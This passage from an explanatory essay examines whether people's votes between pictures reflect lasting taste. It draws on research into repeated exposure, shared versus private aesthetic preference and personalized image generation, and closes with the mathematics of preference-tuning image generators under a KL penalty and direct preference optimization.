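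A quadratic curve is the simplest way to describe such a rise and fall. If *n* is the number of earlier viewings, liking is

$$L(n)=a+bn-cn^2$$

Here *a* is liking at first sight, *b* is the initial gain per viewing, and *c* is how strongly the curve bends downward. Liking peaks after *b*/(2*c*) viewings. Repetition can reverse a vote only if the two pictures differ in *b* or *c*, because otherwise the gap between them stays the same. In an invented example, picture A follows 5 + 0.05*n* − 0.005*n*² and picture B follows 4.5 + 0.10*n* − 0.004*n*². A starts half a point ahead and peaks after five viewings, while B peaks after twelve or thirteen. After nine viewings, B is ahead.

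Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, estimated 268 curves from 81 articles. Overall, the curves had a positive slope and a negative quadratic term. This pattern held for all kinds of visual items but not for sounds. It fits both an inverted U and a curve that rises and then levels off, so it doesn't by itself prove that liking eventually falls. Montoya and colleagues concluded that none of the existing theories, including the two-factor account, adequately explains the findings.

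An earlier review, Bornstein's *Exposure and Affect* (1989), covered the two decades of research after Zajonc's article. Jakesch and Carbon report that it found large effects for polygons and meaningful words but small ones for drawings and paintings. The experiments were also short compared with the time someone might own a picture. *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) reports that the maximum number of exposures averaged about 21, but many researchers still saw ratings decline.

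Repeated viewing typically increases liking by a modest amount. Smith (2025), in *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, cites effects from Montoya and colleagues of 0.22 standard deviations for Chinese characters and 0.41 for polygons. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated item would be higher than one of a new item about 56% of the time for the characters and 61% for the polygons.

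The largest set of data on many repetitions comes from music. Sguerra and colleagues studied 125,000 users of the streaming service Deezer, each of whom encountered at least one of 124 newly released songs 40 times within two months. They treated playing at least 30 seconds of a song as a sign of interest. Interest rose at first, peaked at about the twelfth encounter and then declined. Interest in 30 classic rock albums, which most users probably already knew, only declined.

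The fitted curve is shallow. Its coefficients imply that users listened about 79% of the time at the second encounter, slightly more at the peak, around the twelfth, and about 75% at the fortieth. These users were mostly fans, since others would rarely have encountered a new song 40 times, so the curve probably understates how fast an ordinary listener tires. The result supports the two-factor account in general, but the location of the peak is weak evidence about pictures, partly because a song takes minutes to hear while a picture on a wall is easy to ignore.

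### Impressionist paintings in library books

Cutting (2003) looked for the effect in pictures that people see in everyday life. He took 66 works connected with the collection of his Impressionist friends' art that the painter Gustave Caillebotte left to the French state when he died in 1894. He matched each with another work by the same artist, in a similar style and on a similar subject, usually from about the same time. He and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions of the 132 pictures in 980 books. He used these counts to estimate how likely people were to have seen each picture before.

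In the first study, 166 Cornell students saw each pair for about eight seconds and chose the picture they liked better. They picked the more widely published one 59% of the time, although they claimed to recognise fewer than 3% of the pictures. The preference was equally strong among students with and without an art history course. Cutting repeated the test with other groups and subsets of the pairs.

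| Viewers | Pairs | Chose the more widely published picture |
|---|---|---|
| 166 students | 66 | 59% |
| 19 lecturers and graduate students | 25 | 57% |
| 112 students, a year after the first group | 25 | 58% |
| Children aged 6 to 9 | 24 | 51% |
| 116 students who had seen the pictures in class | 51 | 48% |

The children's result suggests that the widely published pictures have no obvious universal appeal. Two other explanations also failed, because people's preferences were unrelated to how complex a picture looked or how typical it was of Impressionism. The finding on typicality is some evidence against the idea that people prefer typical pictures because they are easy to take in, at least within one style of painting.

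The last group provides the most direct test. At the start of 21 lectures, Cutting showed students a dozen or so pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the term, the less published picture of each pair appeared four times and the other one once. The students later chose the more published picture only 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in the first study. That is a shift of about 63 Elo points, nearly as large as the 69-point gain that Ban and colleagues achieved by tuning FLUX.2-dev. The students had seen the pictures 12 to 84 days before the test, so the effect can last for weeks.

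The two classes took the course two years apart, and Cutting did not assign students to them at random, so other differences between the classes may have contributed to the result. But the more published picture's share fell in 41 of the 50 pairs whose shares changed, so a few unusual pairs are unlikely to explain it.

### Exposure, quality and the canon

Cutting concludes that exposure helps maintain an artistic canon, the set of works that a culture values highly. Museums and publishers reproduce certain paintings, people come to like them, and their demand encourages more reproductions. Works from Caillebotte's collection that now hang in the Musée d'Orsay in Paris appeared about 50 times each in the Cornell books, compared with about 10 times each for the rest of the collection. Students slightly preferred the museum's pictures, but this preference disappeared when Cutting accounted for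 how often each picture had appeared in print.

This gives some experimental support to Herrnstein Smith's argument that lasting works shape the taste by which people judge them. The argument is more about how a canon survives than how it begins. Cutting suspects that historical accident plays a large part in a canon's origin, but his experiments did not test that.

Some of Cutting's colleagues suggested more simply that publishers print the better pictures more often and viewers can see which those are. Cutting replies that a few glimpses in class should not change a judgment of quality. This shows that exposure matters, but it doesn't rule out an effect of quality. After seeing the less published pictures four times as often in class, students were still almost evenly divided between those and the better-known ones. That could be because years of seeing the better-known pictures had offset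 the extra glimpses, or because the better-known pictures were slightly better. Cutting accepts that both exposure and quality could affect preferences, but prefers to explain the results by exposure alone.

The children's results are inconclusive because the children may have lacked both previous exposure to the paintings and the experience to recognise quality. Differences in publication had a correlation of 0.54 with the students' choices, so they account for only about 29% of the variation between pairs.

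### Thomas Kinkade and John Everett Millais

If exposure increased liking regardless of merit, people should also come to like bad paintings. Aaron Meskin and three colleagues tested this with works by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing landscapes whom many critics despise, and John Everett Millais, a respected nineteenth-century English painter. *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013) reports that the researchers chose lesser-known paintings by Millais that roughly matched Kinkade's in subject and colour. Over seven weeks of classes, 57 students saw some of the paintings more often than others. They then rated all 60 images on a 10-point scale.

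The more often students had seen a Kinkade painting, the less they liked it. Their liking for the Millais paintings did not change significantly. One of the researchers says in the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* that people liked the Millais paintings more after exposure, but the nonsignificant change can't support that claim.

The researchers think repeated viewing helped students notice flaws in the Kinkades, such as garish colours and hackneyed imagery. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues propose a rough test of art based on repeated viewing. If people like a work less after seeing it repeatedly, it is probably bad, whereas they should come to like a work that isn't bad more. This resembles Hume's remark that superficial beauty soon palls. If the test is right, repeated viewing would help show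 which winning pictures deserved their votes.

The experiment is weak evidence for such a general rule because it used only one artist for each level of quality. Kinkade and Millais differ in many ways besides quality, and any of those differences could explain the result. Adding more students or more paintings by the same two artists would not fix this. A convincing test would need several admired and several despised artists, and preferably a separate panel to judge the quality of each painting.

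Tedium could also explain the decline without any judgment of quality. If Kinkade's scenes are simpler than Millais's, then under the two-factor account people should tire of them sooner, even if they are just as good. Students may also have disliked the Kinkades from the start. Cutting describes an earlier experiment in which the effect of repeated exposure to abstract paintings depended on whether people's first response was favourable. Initial dislike may reflect a viewer's taste as easily as a painting's quality.

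The Millais paintings did not gain significantly in liking, so they don't clearly pass the proposed test. The researchers also considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan as further examples of bad art, but dropped the idea because they came to like the pictures. If researchers exclude supposedly bad pictures for this reason, the remaining ones will tend to lose appeal with exposure, whatever the cause.

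If the quality explanation is right, students who see a Kinkade repeatedly should become better at pointing out its faults, and those who can name the most should show the largest fall in liking. Boredom alone does not predict this. Researchers could test it by asking students for comments after one viewing and after several.

### Repetition within a single session

In a series of online experiments, Smith found no increase in liking from repeated viewing. In the first, 87 people saw 32 of 64 abstract paintings three times each, for three seconds at a time, and judged whether each was warm or cool in tone, a task meant to hold their attention. They then rated all 64 from 1 to 5. The other experiments were similar, and the last two used surrealist landscapes that Smith made with the image generator DALL·E 2.

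| Items | People | Question | Average for new items | Average for repeated items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 abstract paintings | 87 | Liking | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 20 abstract paintings | 82 | Liking | 2.98 | 2.97 |
| The same 20 paintings | 84 | Being moved | 3.19 | 2.96 |
| 24 Chinese characters, five repetitions | 36 | Beauty | 3.38 | 3.44 |
| 42 AI-made landscapes | 88 | Liking | 3.13 | 3.17 |
| The same 42 landscapes | 303 | Liking | 3.11 | 3.13 |

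For the second experiment, Smith selected the 20 paintings whose ratings had risen most with repetition in the first. Among new participants, repetition did not raise the ratings of those paintings, so the earlier gains were probably due to chance.

The only clear change appeared in a separate group, who rated how moving they found the same 20 paintings, meaning how beautiful, compelling or powerful. The instructions explained that a strange or even ugly picture could be moving. Repeated paintings scored 0.23 points lower than new ones (p < 0.001), and chance would not easily explain the difference between this result and the one for liking. A picture can therefore become less moving after three short viewings while people go on liking it just as much, and votes for the more liked picture would not measure that loss.

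Smith suggests that repeatedly searching an abstract painting for meaning takes effort and may become unpleasant. The first sight of a powerful picture may also include some surprise, which can't be repeated. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and Smith did not test whether the AI-made landscapes lose force in the same way.

Smith also asked participants whether a human or an AI had made each landscape. They had read that the set included both kinds, although DALL·E 2 had made every picture. Repeated pictures seemed more likely to be human-made in the experiment with 88 people (p = 0.016), but this result did not replicate in the one with 303. The larger experiment tightly limits how much repetition could have increased liking. The estimated gain was 0.04 standard deviations, which would raise a win rate of 50% to about 51%.

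Smith's results don't contradict Cutting's, because the experiments differ in timing. Smith's participants did all their viewing and rating in one short session, while Cutting's students saw the pictures on different days over a term. According to Cutting, Bornstein's review found weak effects after short delays and stronger ones after longer delays. Smith's method also produced no clear effect with Chinese characters, although earlier experiments had found one. That test had only 36 participants, too few to determine whether the method was at fault.

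Three repetitions are too few to show whether people would eventually tire of the landscapes. In the experiment by Belke and colleagues, even after people had looked at a portrait 20 times without being asked to evaluate it, their liking for it had changed only slightly. Neither experiment measured liking after a picture had been on someone's screen for a month.

### Which pictures wear out sooner

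Berlyne predicted that repetition makes simple pictures less pleasant and complex ones more pleasant. This follows from the arousal curve described earlier, because a picture becomes less novel, and therefore less arousing, each time it is seen. A complex picture that was too arousing at first moves towards the peak of the curve, while a simple, mildly arousing one becomes dull.

Laboratory evidence partly supports this. Cutting reports that the mere exposure effect was stronger for complex items in six of the nine published studies that Bornstein reviewed on the question. But of two experiments with abstract paintings, one favoured complex pictures and the other favoured simple ones. Jakesch and Carbon had 60 blindfolded students rate small pieces of wood and stone after handling some of them ten times, some twice and some not at all. Liking rose with repetition only for the complex stone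 objects. When another 30 students could also see the objects, repetition had no significant effect on the ratings.

Song, Kwak and Kim (2021), in *Familiarity and Novelty in Aesthetic Preference*, found nearly the reverse of Berlyne's prediction in choices between paintings. They showed 21 people pairs in which one painting stayed the same for 15 trials while the other was new each time. An earlier group had rated each repeated painting near the middle of its set. From the fourth trial on, people preferred the familiar painting when the paintings were simple portraits. They preferred the new one when the paintings were complex landscapes or abstract works, whether simple or complex. They showed no significant preference for complex portraits or simple landscapes.

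The study measures what people want to see next better than it measures satiation, because a preference for the new painting doesn't necessarily mean that people liked the old one less than before. Someone might choose to look at a new landscape today and still want to keep the old one on the wall. People may have been curious about a picture they had not yet explored, and they did look at the new painting more often, especially when the paintings were complex.

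The study is more informative about the votes in Pick-a-Pic, where the winning picture stayed on screen and was compared with a new one. If familiarity increases liking for simple portraits but reduces it for complex landscapes and abstract pictures, keeping the winner on screen may have biased votes toward it in the first case and against it in the second. The study had only 21 participants, all without art training, so the pattern needs confirmation before anyone corrects votes for it.

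None of these experiments varied how vivid a picture was. The Kinkade result suggests that people may tire of gaudy pictures fastest, but under Berlyne's theory, repetition should make an over-exciting picture less arousing and therefore more pleasant. Researchers could test this by showing people more and less saturated versions of the same pictures over several weeks. For now, the evidence that people soon tire of simple pictures is mixed, but somewhat better than the evidence that they soon tire of vivid ones.

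### From the first look to later ones

First-look liking seems to predict liking after a few more views. In a rough check using Cutting's published percentages for 14 colour pairs by Caillebotte, Cézanne and Degas, vote shares in the first class correlate at 0.85 with those in the class that had seen the pictures during lectures. The majority preferred a different picture in only two pairs. In one of those, Caillebotte's better-known painting of men scraping a floor fell from 77% to 41% of the vote against a less published version. Two other groups that hadn't seen the pictures in class gave it 57% and 67%, so exposure may explain only part of the fall.

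That check compares different groups of people, and the second group had seen each picture in class at most four times. None of these experiments followed the same people from a first choice between two pictures through months of living with both. The prediction for long use therefore depends on how much repetition can change liking and whether it changes liking for both pictures equally.

Whether an initial lead survives repeated viewing depends heavily on its size. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, a 75% win rate corresponds to a gap in liking of about 0.95 standard deviations, more than twice the gain that repetition typically produces for polygons. That lead would probably survive ordinary differences in how fast people tire of the pictures. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.36, which a large difference could remove. For the two best art generators on Arena, the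 expected win rate of 50.6% corresponds to a gap of about 0.02. If people tired of the leader's pictures even slightly faster, repeated viewing could reverse that ranking.

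## What one score for a whole crowd captures

Even if repeated viewing never changed how much people liked a picture, a single score for each picture could misrepresent the voters, because their tastes may differ. The Bradley–Terry model puts all pictures on one scale. Real votes may not fit a single scale, but researchers can test whether they do.

### Twenty paintings in every possible pair

In *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, Kattner and Gast used 20 little-known abstract paintings, five each by Jean Dubuffet, André Masson, Robert Motherwell and John Wells. They showed 145 people all 190 pairs and asked which painting they liked better. One person seemed to choose at random, so the analysis covers the other 144.

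The choices first had to be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If they prefer C to A instead, their choices form a circle that no ranking can describe. Twenty paintings make 1,140 sets of three, and random choices would produce about 285 circles. The participants averaged 39 circles, so most of them had a fairly consistent ranking of their own.

A crowd's majority preferences can form a cycle even when no member's own preferences do. Suppose three people rank three pictures A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores can reproduce the majorities. Kattner and Gast therefore ran a separate test of the crowd's choices against three requirements.

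| Transitivity | If majorities prefer A to B and B to C, then | Violations in 1,140 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | a majority prefers A to C | 2 |
| Moderate | that majority is larger than the smaller of the other two | 12 |
| Strong | that majority is larger than both of the others | 206 |

The Bradley–Terry model implies strong transitivity because the gaps between its scores add up. The crowd violated strong transitivity in 18% of cases, but chance alone produces many violations when vote shares are close. The votes did not differ significantly from the model's predictions overall (p = 0.63). For example, the model predicts that 94% of people would choose the most popular painting, a Wells, over the least popular, a Dubuffet, and 137 of the 144 people (95%) did.

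The scores also matched how much people liked the paintings on average. Participants rated each painting from −10 to 10 before and after making the choices. Average ratings rose almost linearly with the Bradley–Terry scores, which accounted for 89% of the variation in average ratings before the choices and 97% after.

The two rounds of average ratings correlated at 0.92, but both took place in one session of about 12 minutes, so the correlation doesn't show that the crowd's ranking would last.

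### Why faces needed another number

Kattner and Gast repeated the experiment with 20 young faces, ten male and ten female, and this time the Bradley–Terry model did not fit. The 196 people in the analysis were again fairly consistent, and the crowd broke weak transitivity only twice. But the votes differed from the model's predictions by more than chance would explain (p = 0.003).

The researchers then tried a more flexible model called elimination by aspects. In this model, people choose by features that one option has and the other lacks, so shared features don't affect the choice. They added a single weight for the gender of the face, which matters only when a man's face is compared with a woman's. With that addition, the misfit was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

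The plain Bradley–Terry model also fitted women's votes and men's votes separately (p = 0.70 for each). The two groups ranked the faces somewhat differently, so part of the model's original failure to fit may have come from combining their votes. But a misfit is also harder to detect in a smaller group, so these two good fits are weaker evidence than they appear.

### Two crowds behind one score

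Although a bad fit can reveal a mixed crowd, a model can also fit the votes well when the voters disagree. Suppose two equally large groups vote on pictures X, Y and Z, and the Bradley–Terry model describes each group exactly.

| Contest | First group | Second group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Z | X wins 70% | Z wins 90% | Z wins 60% |
| Y against Z | Z wins 90% | Y wins 70% | Z wins 60% |
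| X against Y | X wins 95% | Y wins 95% | Tie |

Scores of 0 for X, 0 for Y and 0.41 for Z reproduce the last column perfectly, yet Z is neither group's first choice. The combined results would look the same if every voter slightly preferred Z and had no preference between X and Y.

If each group chose among all three pictures at once according to its own scores, X and Y would each get about 35% of the choices and Z would get 29%, but the combined scores predict 43% for Z.

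Z is still a sensible choice for a shared office with room for one poster, since X would annoy the second group and Y would annoy the first. But an image generator can give each person a different picture, and each group would prefer its own favourite to Z 70% of the time.

The votes on abstract paintings were split enough to allow for many such differences. The winning Wells beat every other painting, but 62 of the 144 people preferred one of the Massons to it. Kattner and Gast published the counts for every pair, from which one can calculate that always predicting the majority's choice would have been right 68% of the time. No single score per painting could do better on those votes. The other 32% of votes reflect both individual taste and momentary lapses.

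### How much taste people share

Researchers can separate private taste from lapses by asking the same people twice. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. About half rated by their own taste, and the others rated how much people in general would like each picture.

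With *s* for shared taste and *p* for private but repeatable taste, as before, the private part of repeatable taste is

$$\frac{p}{s+p}$$

Among the women who rated by their own taste, the share due to private taste was 74% for abstract art and 36% for faces. When Leder and colleagues also counted a general tendency to give high ratings as private taste, the figures rose to 79% and 44%. The lower figures suit pairwise votes better, because someone who tends to rate everything highly still has to pick one of the two pictures.

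Two women's ratings of the artworks correlated at only about 0.2, but the group's average had a reliability of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Averaging cancelled out most of the differences between individuals, as it did for the web pages. So the stable averages in Kattner and Gast's experiment are compatible with strong disagreement between individuals. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports the same pattern for a standard set of images. Average beauty ratings from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.976, while two individual participants' ratings correlated at about 0.40.

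How much people agree depends on the subject. Isik and Vessel cite earlier results for still pictures, in which researchers correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's.

| Pictures | Correlation with everyone else's average |
|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 |
| Natural landscapes | 0.60 |
| Architecture | 0.38–0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.31 |

Squaring these correlations shows that the crowd's average accounts for about 72% of the variation in one person's ratings of faces, but only 10% for artworks. Natural subjects don't guarantee agreement as strong as that for faces. When Isik and Vessel used landscape videos, the correlations for people's overall ratings were between 0.39 and 0.54, mostly lower than for landscape photographs.

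Carelessness does not fully explain why people disagree about art. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains*, found that people were about as consistent with their own earlier ratings for paintings and architecture as for faces and landscapes. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018) suggests that people agree about landscapes because they tend to like open views, water and signs of human use. Art has no such clear relevance to most people's lives, so their tastes have less reason to converge. That explanation is plausible, but the agreement figures alone do not test it.

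The women in the study by Leder and colleagues were also fairly consistent over the week, with an average test–retest correlation of 0.71 for art and 0.80 for faces. Private taste therefore passes at least a short version of the first test of durable value. Averaging it away in a crowd score discards a lasting part of people's liking along with the noise.

People can judge what others will like better for some pictures than for others. In one study, some women guessed other people's taste and others gave their own ratings. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 for faces and 0.64 for abstract art. HPD v2's contractors, who had to consider universal as well as personal appeal, could probably judge universal appeal better for a portrait than for an abstract picture.

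### A spread of tastes rather than two camps

Real crowds rarely divide as neatly as the groups that favoured X and Y. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* found that its 553 raters of artworks differed mainly in how much they liked abstract art compared with figurative art. The crowd as a whole leaned towards figurative works, while 28% of the raters leaned towards abstract ones. But tastes varied continuously around a single peak, so the 28% were one end of the same distribution rather than a separate group.

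In the same analysis, about 9.6% of the art raters had tastes that were opposite to the crowd's overall, compared with 1.6% of raters in a large collection of face ratings. People who judge faces seem to differ mainly in how much weight they give to features that nearly everyone likes.

These percentages depend on who is voting. When 129 university students in Japan and China rated some of the same artworks, only 3.1% had a rating pattern that ran against their group's. The difference could come from culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale. A developer therefore can't assume that one crowd's level of disagreement applies to the users of an image generator.

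### Whether a picture for everyone suits anyone

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that a model trained on a single score for everyone hardly learns people's preferences at all. Gwern compares the result to a suit cut to fit all customers, which may fit none of them. Recruiting better or more varied raters would not help, because their votes would still go into one average. Gwern also expects the problem to get worse as developers select more strictly, since the picture with the highest average score is unlikely to be any one person's favourite.

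A rough calculation with the figures from Leder and colleagues supports part of this argument. If shared and private taste are independent, the correlation between one person's lasting taste and a perfect crowd score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s}{s+p}}$$

or about 0.5 for abstract art and 0.8 for faces. Suppose that a developer picks the best of 10,000 abstract pictures by the crowd score. If liking follows a bell curve, that picture will be about 3.9 standard deviations above average on the crowd's scale. A typical person will like it about 1.9 standard deviations more than an average picture, while the favourite that this person would pick from the same 10,000 will be 3.9 above.

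Hardly anyone would call the crowd's winner the best of the 10,000, but the typical person would like it more than about 97% of the others, and only about one person in 80 would find it worse than average. On these assumptions, a picture chosen for everyone suits most people quite well, but far less well than their own favorite would. The loss is smaller for faces, because a typical person would rate the crowd's winner about 3.1 standard deviations above average.

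The main reason to keep a crowd score as a default is that a generator has no information about a new user's taste, and shared taste is the best available guess. People can also agree well about generated pictures. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared the same 400 pairs, and when neither of two annotators called a tie, they chose the same picture 83.8% of the time. Some of the prompts tested whether a generator follows instructions, where one picture can be wrong, so agreement about style alone may be lower.

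Another result gives the default less support than it seems to, because it shows that an average is a safe guess but not that it captures what people want. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that a person's beauty ratings were closest to the human average, further from the average of AI ratings, and furthest from another individual's ratings. The human average would be closer than another individual even if people shared no taste. If everyone's ratings were unrelated, the average squared difference between two people would be nearly twice the difference between one person and the average.

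### Predicting one person's votes

A generator could start from the crowd's taste and adjust to each user. *Personalize at Test Time* tests this on 631 Pick-a-Pic users. An AI model first labelled pictures for 512 visual attributes, such as style, colours and mood, and the researchers compressed these labels into 50 dimensions. They then trained a network to score any picture on each dimension. If *S*(*x*) is the list of 50 scores for picture *x*, the predicted score for user *u* is

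$$r_u(x)=(G+b_u)\cdot S(x)$$

*G* contains the crowd's weights for the dimensions, and *b* contains the user's departures from them. The fitting procedure penalises large departures, so a user's weights stay close to the crowd's when they have few votes and can move further away as they add more.

The researchers set aside 50 votes from each user for testing. Personal weights predicted about 77% of these votes correctly, compared with 69.5% for one set of weights for everyone. The gain was between 5.5 and 7.9 percentage points in every group of users, from those with 11 to 20 training votes to those with more than 60. Successive Pick-a-Pic votes often share a prompt and a picture, so if the training and test votes came from the same session, the test was easier than predicting what a user will like in a new session.

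*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain for new users. The researchers collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 pictures from two recent generators, with 15 people rating each picture. Their model estimates a new user's taste from 15 ratings by finding earlier users who liked similar pictures. The table compares these results with those for artworks and faces in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*.

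| Study and measure | Data from each person | Crowd prediction | Personal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Personalize at Test Time*, correct votes | 31–60 votes | 69.3% | 77.1% |
| Maerten and colleagues, correct order of two pictures | 15 ratings | 64.3% | 66.3% |
| *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, correlation for artworks | 100 ratings | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| The same, for faces | 20 ratings | 0.59 | 0.62 |

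The 64.3% in the second row comes from HPSv3, the best of the general preference models that Maerten and colleagues tested. Their model's two-point lead over HPSv3 may not come from personalization, because HPSv3 was not trained on their ratings. In a further test across three collections of pictures, removing each user's identity from their model raised its accuracy for new users from 70.6% to 71.9%, but lowered it from 73.1% to 71.2% for users whose ratings it was trained on. Fifteen ratings may therefore be too few for this method, which works better for people who have already rated hundreds of pictures.

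Pairs on which people disagree are a harder test, because a crowd score predicts the same choice for everyone, so it can do no better than chance. On these pairs, the model was right 61.4% of the time for known users and 55.2% for new ones, which suggests it had learned something about individual taste, but far from all of it.

Maerten and colleagues also checked whether people prefer pictures made for them. They used their model to rewrite 18 prompts for each of six users and collected 7,650 comparisons of the resulting pictures. Pictures made for the voter scored 1,065 Elo points, those made for another user scored 1,038, and those from the original prompts scored 1,016. A picture made for the voter should therefore beat one made for another user 54% of the time and one from the original prompt 57% of the time. Nearly half of the gain over the original prompts came from changes that suited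 other people too.

Prompts rewritten to raise scores from two general preference models, HPSv3 and Q-Align, did worse than the original prompts, at 959 and 922 points respectively. Averaging people's tastes can't fully explain this, since pictures made for a different individual beat those from the original prompts. The models' scores may be a poor measure of what people like once a program searches for pictures that score highly.

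In some other tests of personalized pictures, the users themselves did not judge the results. GPT-5.5, working from a description of each user's taste, chose pictures guided by the weights from *Personalize at Test Time* over those of the unadjusted generator 63.0% of the time. Pictures made by adding such a description to the prompt won 55.7% of the time. *Premier* (2026) adapts a generator to eight pictures that a user liked. Its human judges preferred the results to those of competing methods, but they had to infer the user's taste from six pictures.

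Midjourney, a commercial image generator, lets users personalize its images with their own ratings. In *Midjourney Personalization Flaws*, Gwern calls the feature inefficient, noisy and crude but still recommends it. Gwern had given it more than 9,000 ratings by the time of *good ai samples*, far more than most people are likely to give. A service that learned from 20 or 30 well-chosen pairs would be more practical, and the Pick-a-Pic results suggest that this many votes can help.

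Personal scores would still have the weaknesses of quick votes. If someone tends to choose the brighter picture at first sight but tires of it within a week, a model that predicts that person's votes perfectly will still score bright pictures higher. To find out whether personalization also improves lasting enjoyment, researchers would have to give people some pictures chosen by the crowd score and some chosen by their personal score, then ask weeks later which ones they still wanted to keep.

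## What tuning on the votes maximizes

Developers use a preference model's scores in the same way whether it predicts one person's votes or a crowd's. They train the generator to make pictures that score higher, usually with a penalty for differing from the base model. This objective has an exact solution, so one can calculate how much a given lead in the votes should change what the generator makes.

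### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, let *p*₀(*x*) be the probability that the base model makes picture *x*, *p*(*x*) the probability after tuning, and *s*(*x*) the preference score. Developers look for the *p* that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[s(x)]-\beta\,D(p\,\|\,p_0),\qquad D(p\,\|\,p_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\!\left[\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\right]$$

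The left-hand term is the average score of the tuned generator's pictures. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the tuned generator has drifted from the base model. It is zero when each picture is equally likely under both models, and it grows as the tuned one favours pictures that the base model rarely makes. The number β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the output varied and keeps the model close to the kind of output on which the preference scores are accurate. That paper is about language models, but *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) gives the same objective for image generators.

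The solution is

$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{s(x)/\beta}$$

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the equation for the score, which gives *s*(*x*) = β ln(*p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)) + β ln *Z*, and put that into the objective. The objective becomes

$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

Tuning cannot change β ln *Z*, and *D* is never negative, so the objective is largest when *D* is zero and *p* equals *p*\*.

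The optimum therefore multiplies each picture's base probability by *e* to the power of its score divided by β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this can magnify small differences in score. Adding a fixed amount to a picture's score multiplies its probability by a fixed factor, which is enormous when β is small.

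### From 60% of the votes to 98% of the pictures

Under the Bradley–Terry model, *e* to the power of a score gap equals the odds of winning a vote. If picture A wins a share *P* of its votes against picture B, then after ideal tuning

$$\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(B)}=\frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)}\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose that, for the prompt "a country road", a base model produces pictures in a glowing style half the time and a muted style the other half, and that all pictures in the same style have the same score. The glowing style wins 60% of the votes against the muted style, so its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. With β = 1, the tuned generator produces glowing and muted pictures in that same ratio, so 60% of its output is glowing. With β = 0.1, the ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so 98% of its output is glowing.

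| Glowing style's share of the votes | Its share of the output at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | Over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same rule for language models and use the 80% case as their example. They report that developers of these models typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. In image generation, *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses 0.01, but its reward is a yes-or-no verdict instead of a Bradley–Terry score, so the table does not apply to it directly. The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

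The table shows the output that would maximize the objective, but training usually stops before reaching it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, accept that stopping early reduces the imbalance but note that the target remains skewed. They also show that the output matches the vote shares only when β is 1 and the base model makes all the options equally often. If the glowing style had started at 10% of the output, tuning with β = 0.1 would have brought it to about 87%. A style that the base model never makes stays at zero, however many votes it would win. Without any penalty, a style with 51% of the votes would make up all of the output. All of this would happen even if the preference model predicted every vote share perfectly.

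Using the majority's favourite style almost exclusively may be reasonable. Suppose that 60 people in 100 always prefer the glowing style and 40 always prefer the muted one. A generator that matched these shares would give a random person their preferred style 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always used the glowing style would do so 60% of the time. Always following the majority is therefore the better policy when making a single picture for an unknown user. Slocum and colleagues add that disagreement in the votes may be noise, in which case exaggerating the majority's preference filters it out. But the 40 people who prefer the muted style almost never get it unless they ask for it.

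A developer can also change the objective. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty in two, so that one weight controls how varied the output is and another controls how closely it follows the base model. Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a reward for variety that makes the output match the vote shares. Both groups tested their methods on language models. Slocum and colleagues got the best results from a compromise between variety and quality, because quality began to fall when they increased variety too much.

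### Tuning without a preference model

Direct preference optimization, which skips the preference model, aims at the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues started from the equation that expresses a picture's score through the tuned and base probabilities. The unknown constant β ln *Z* is the same for two pictures with the same prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

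$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{p(A)}{p_0(A)}-\beta\ln\frac{p(B)}{p_0(B)}\right)$$

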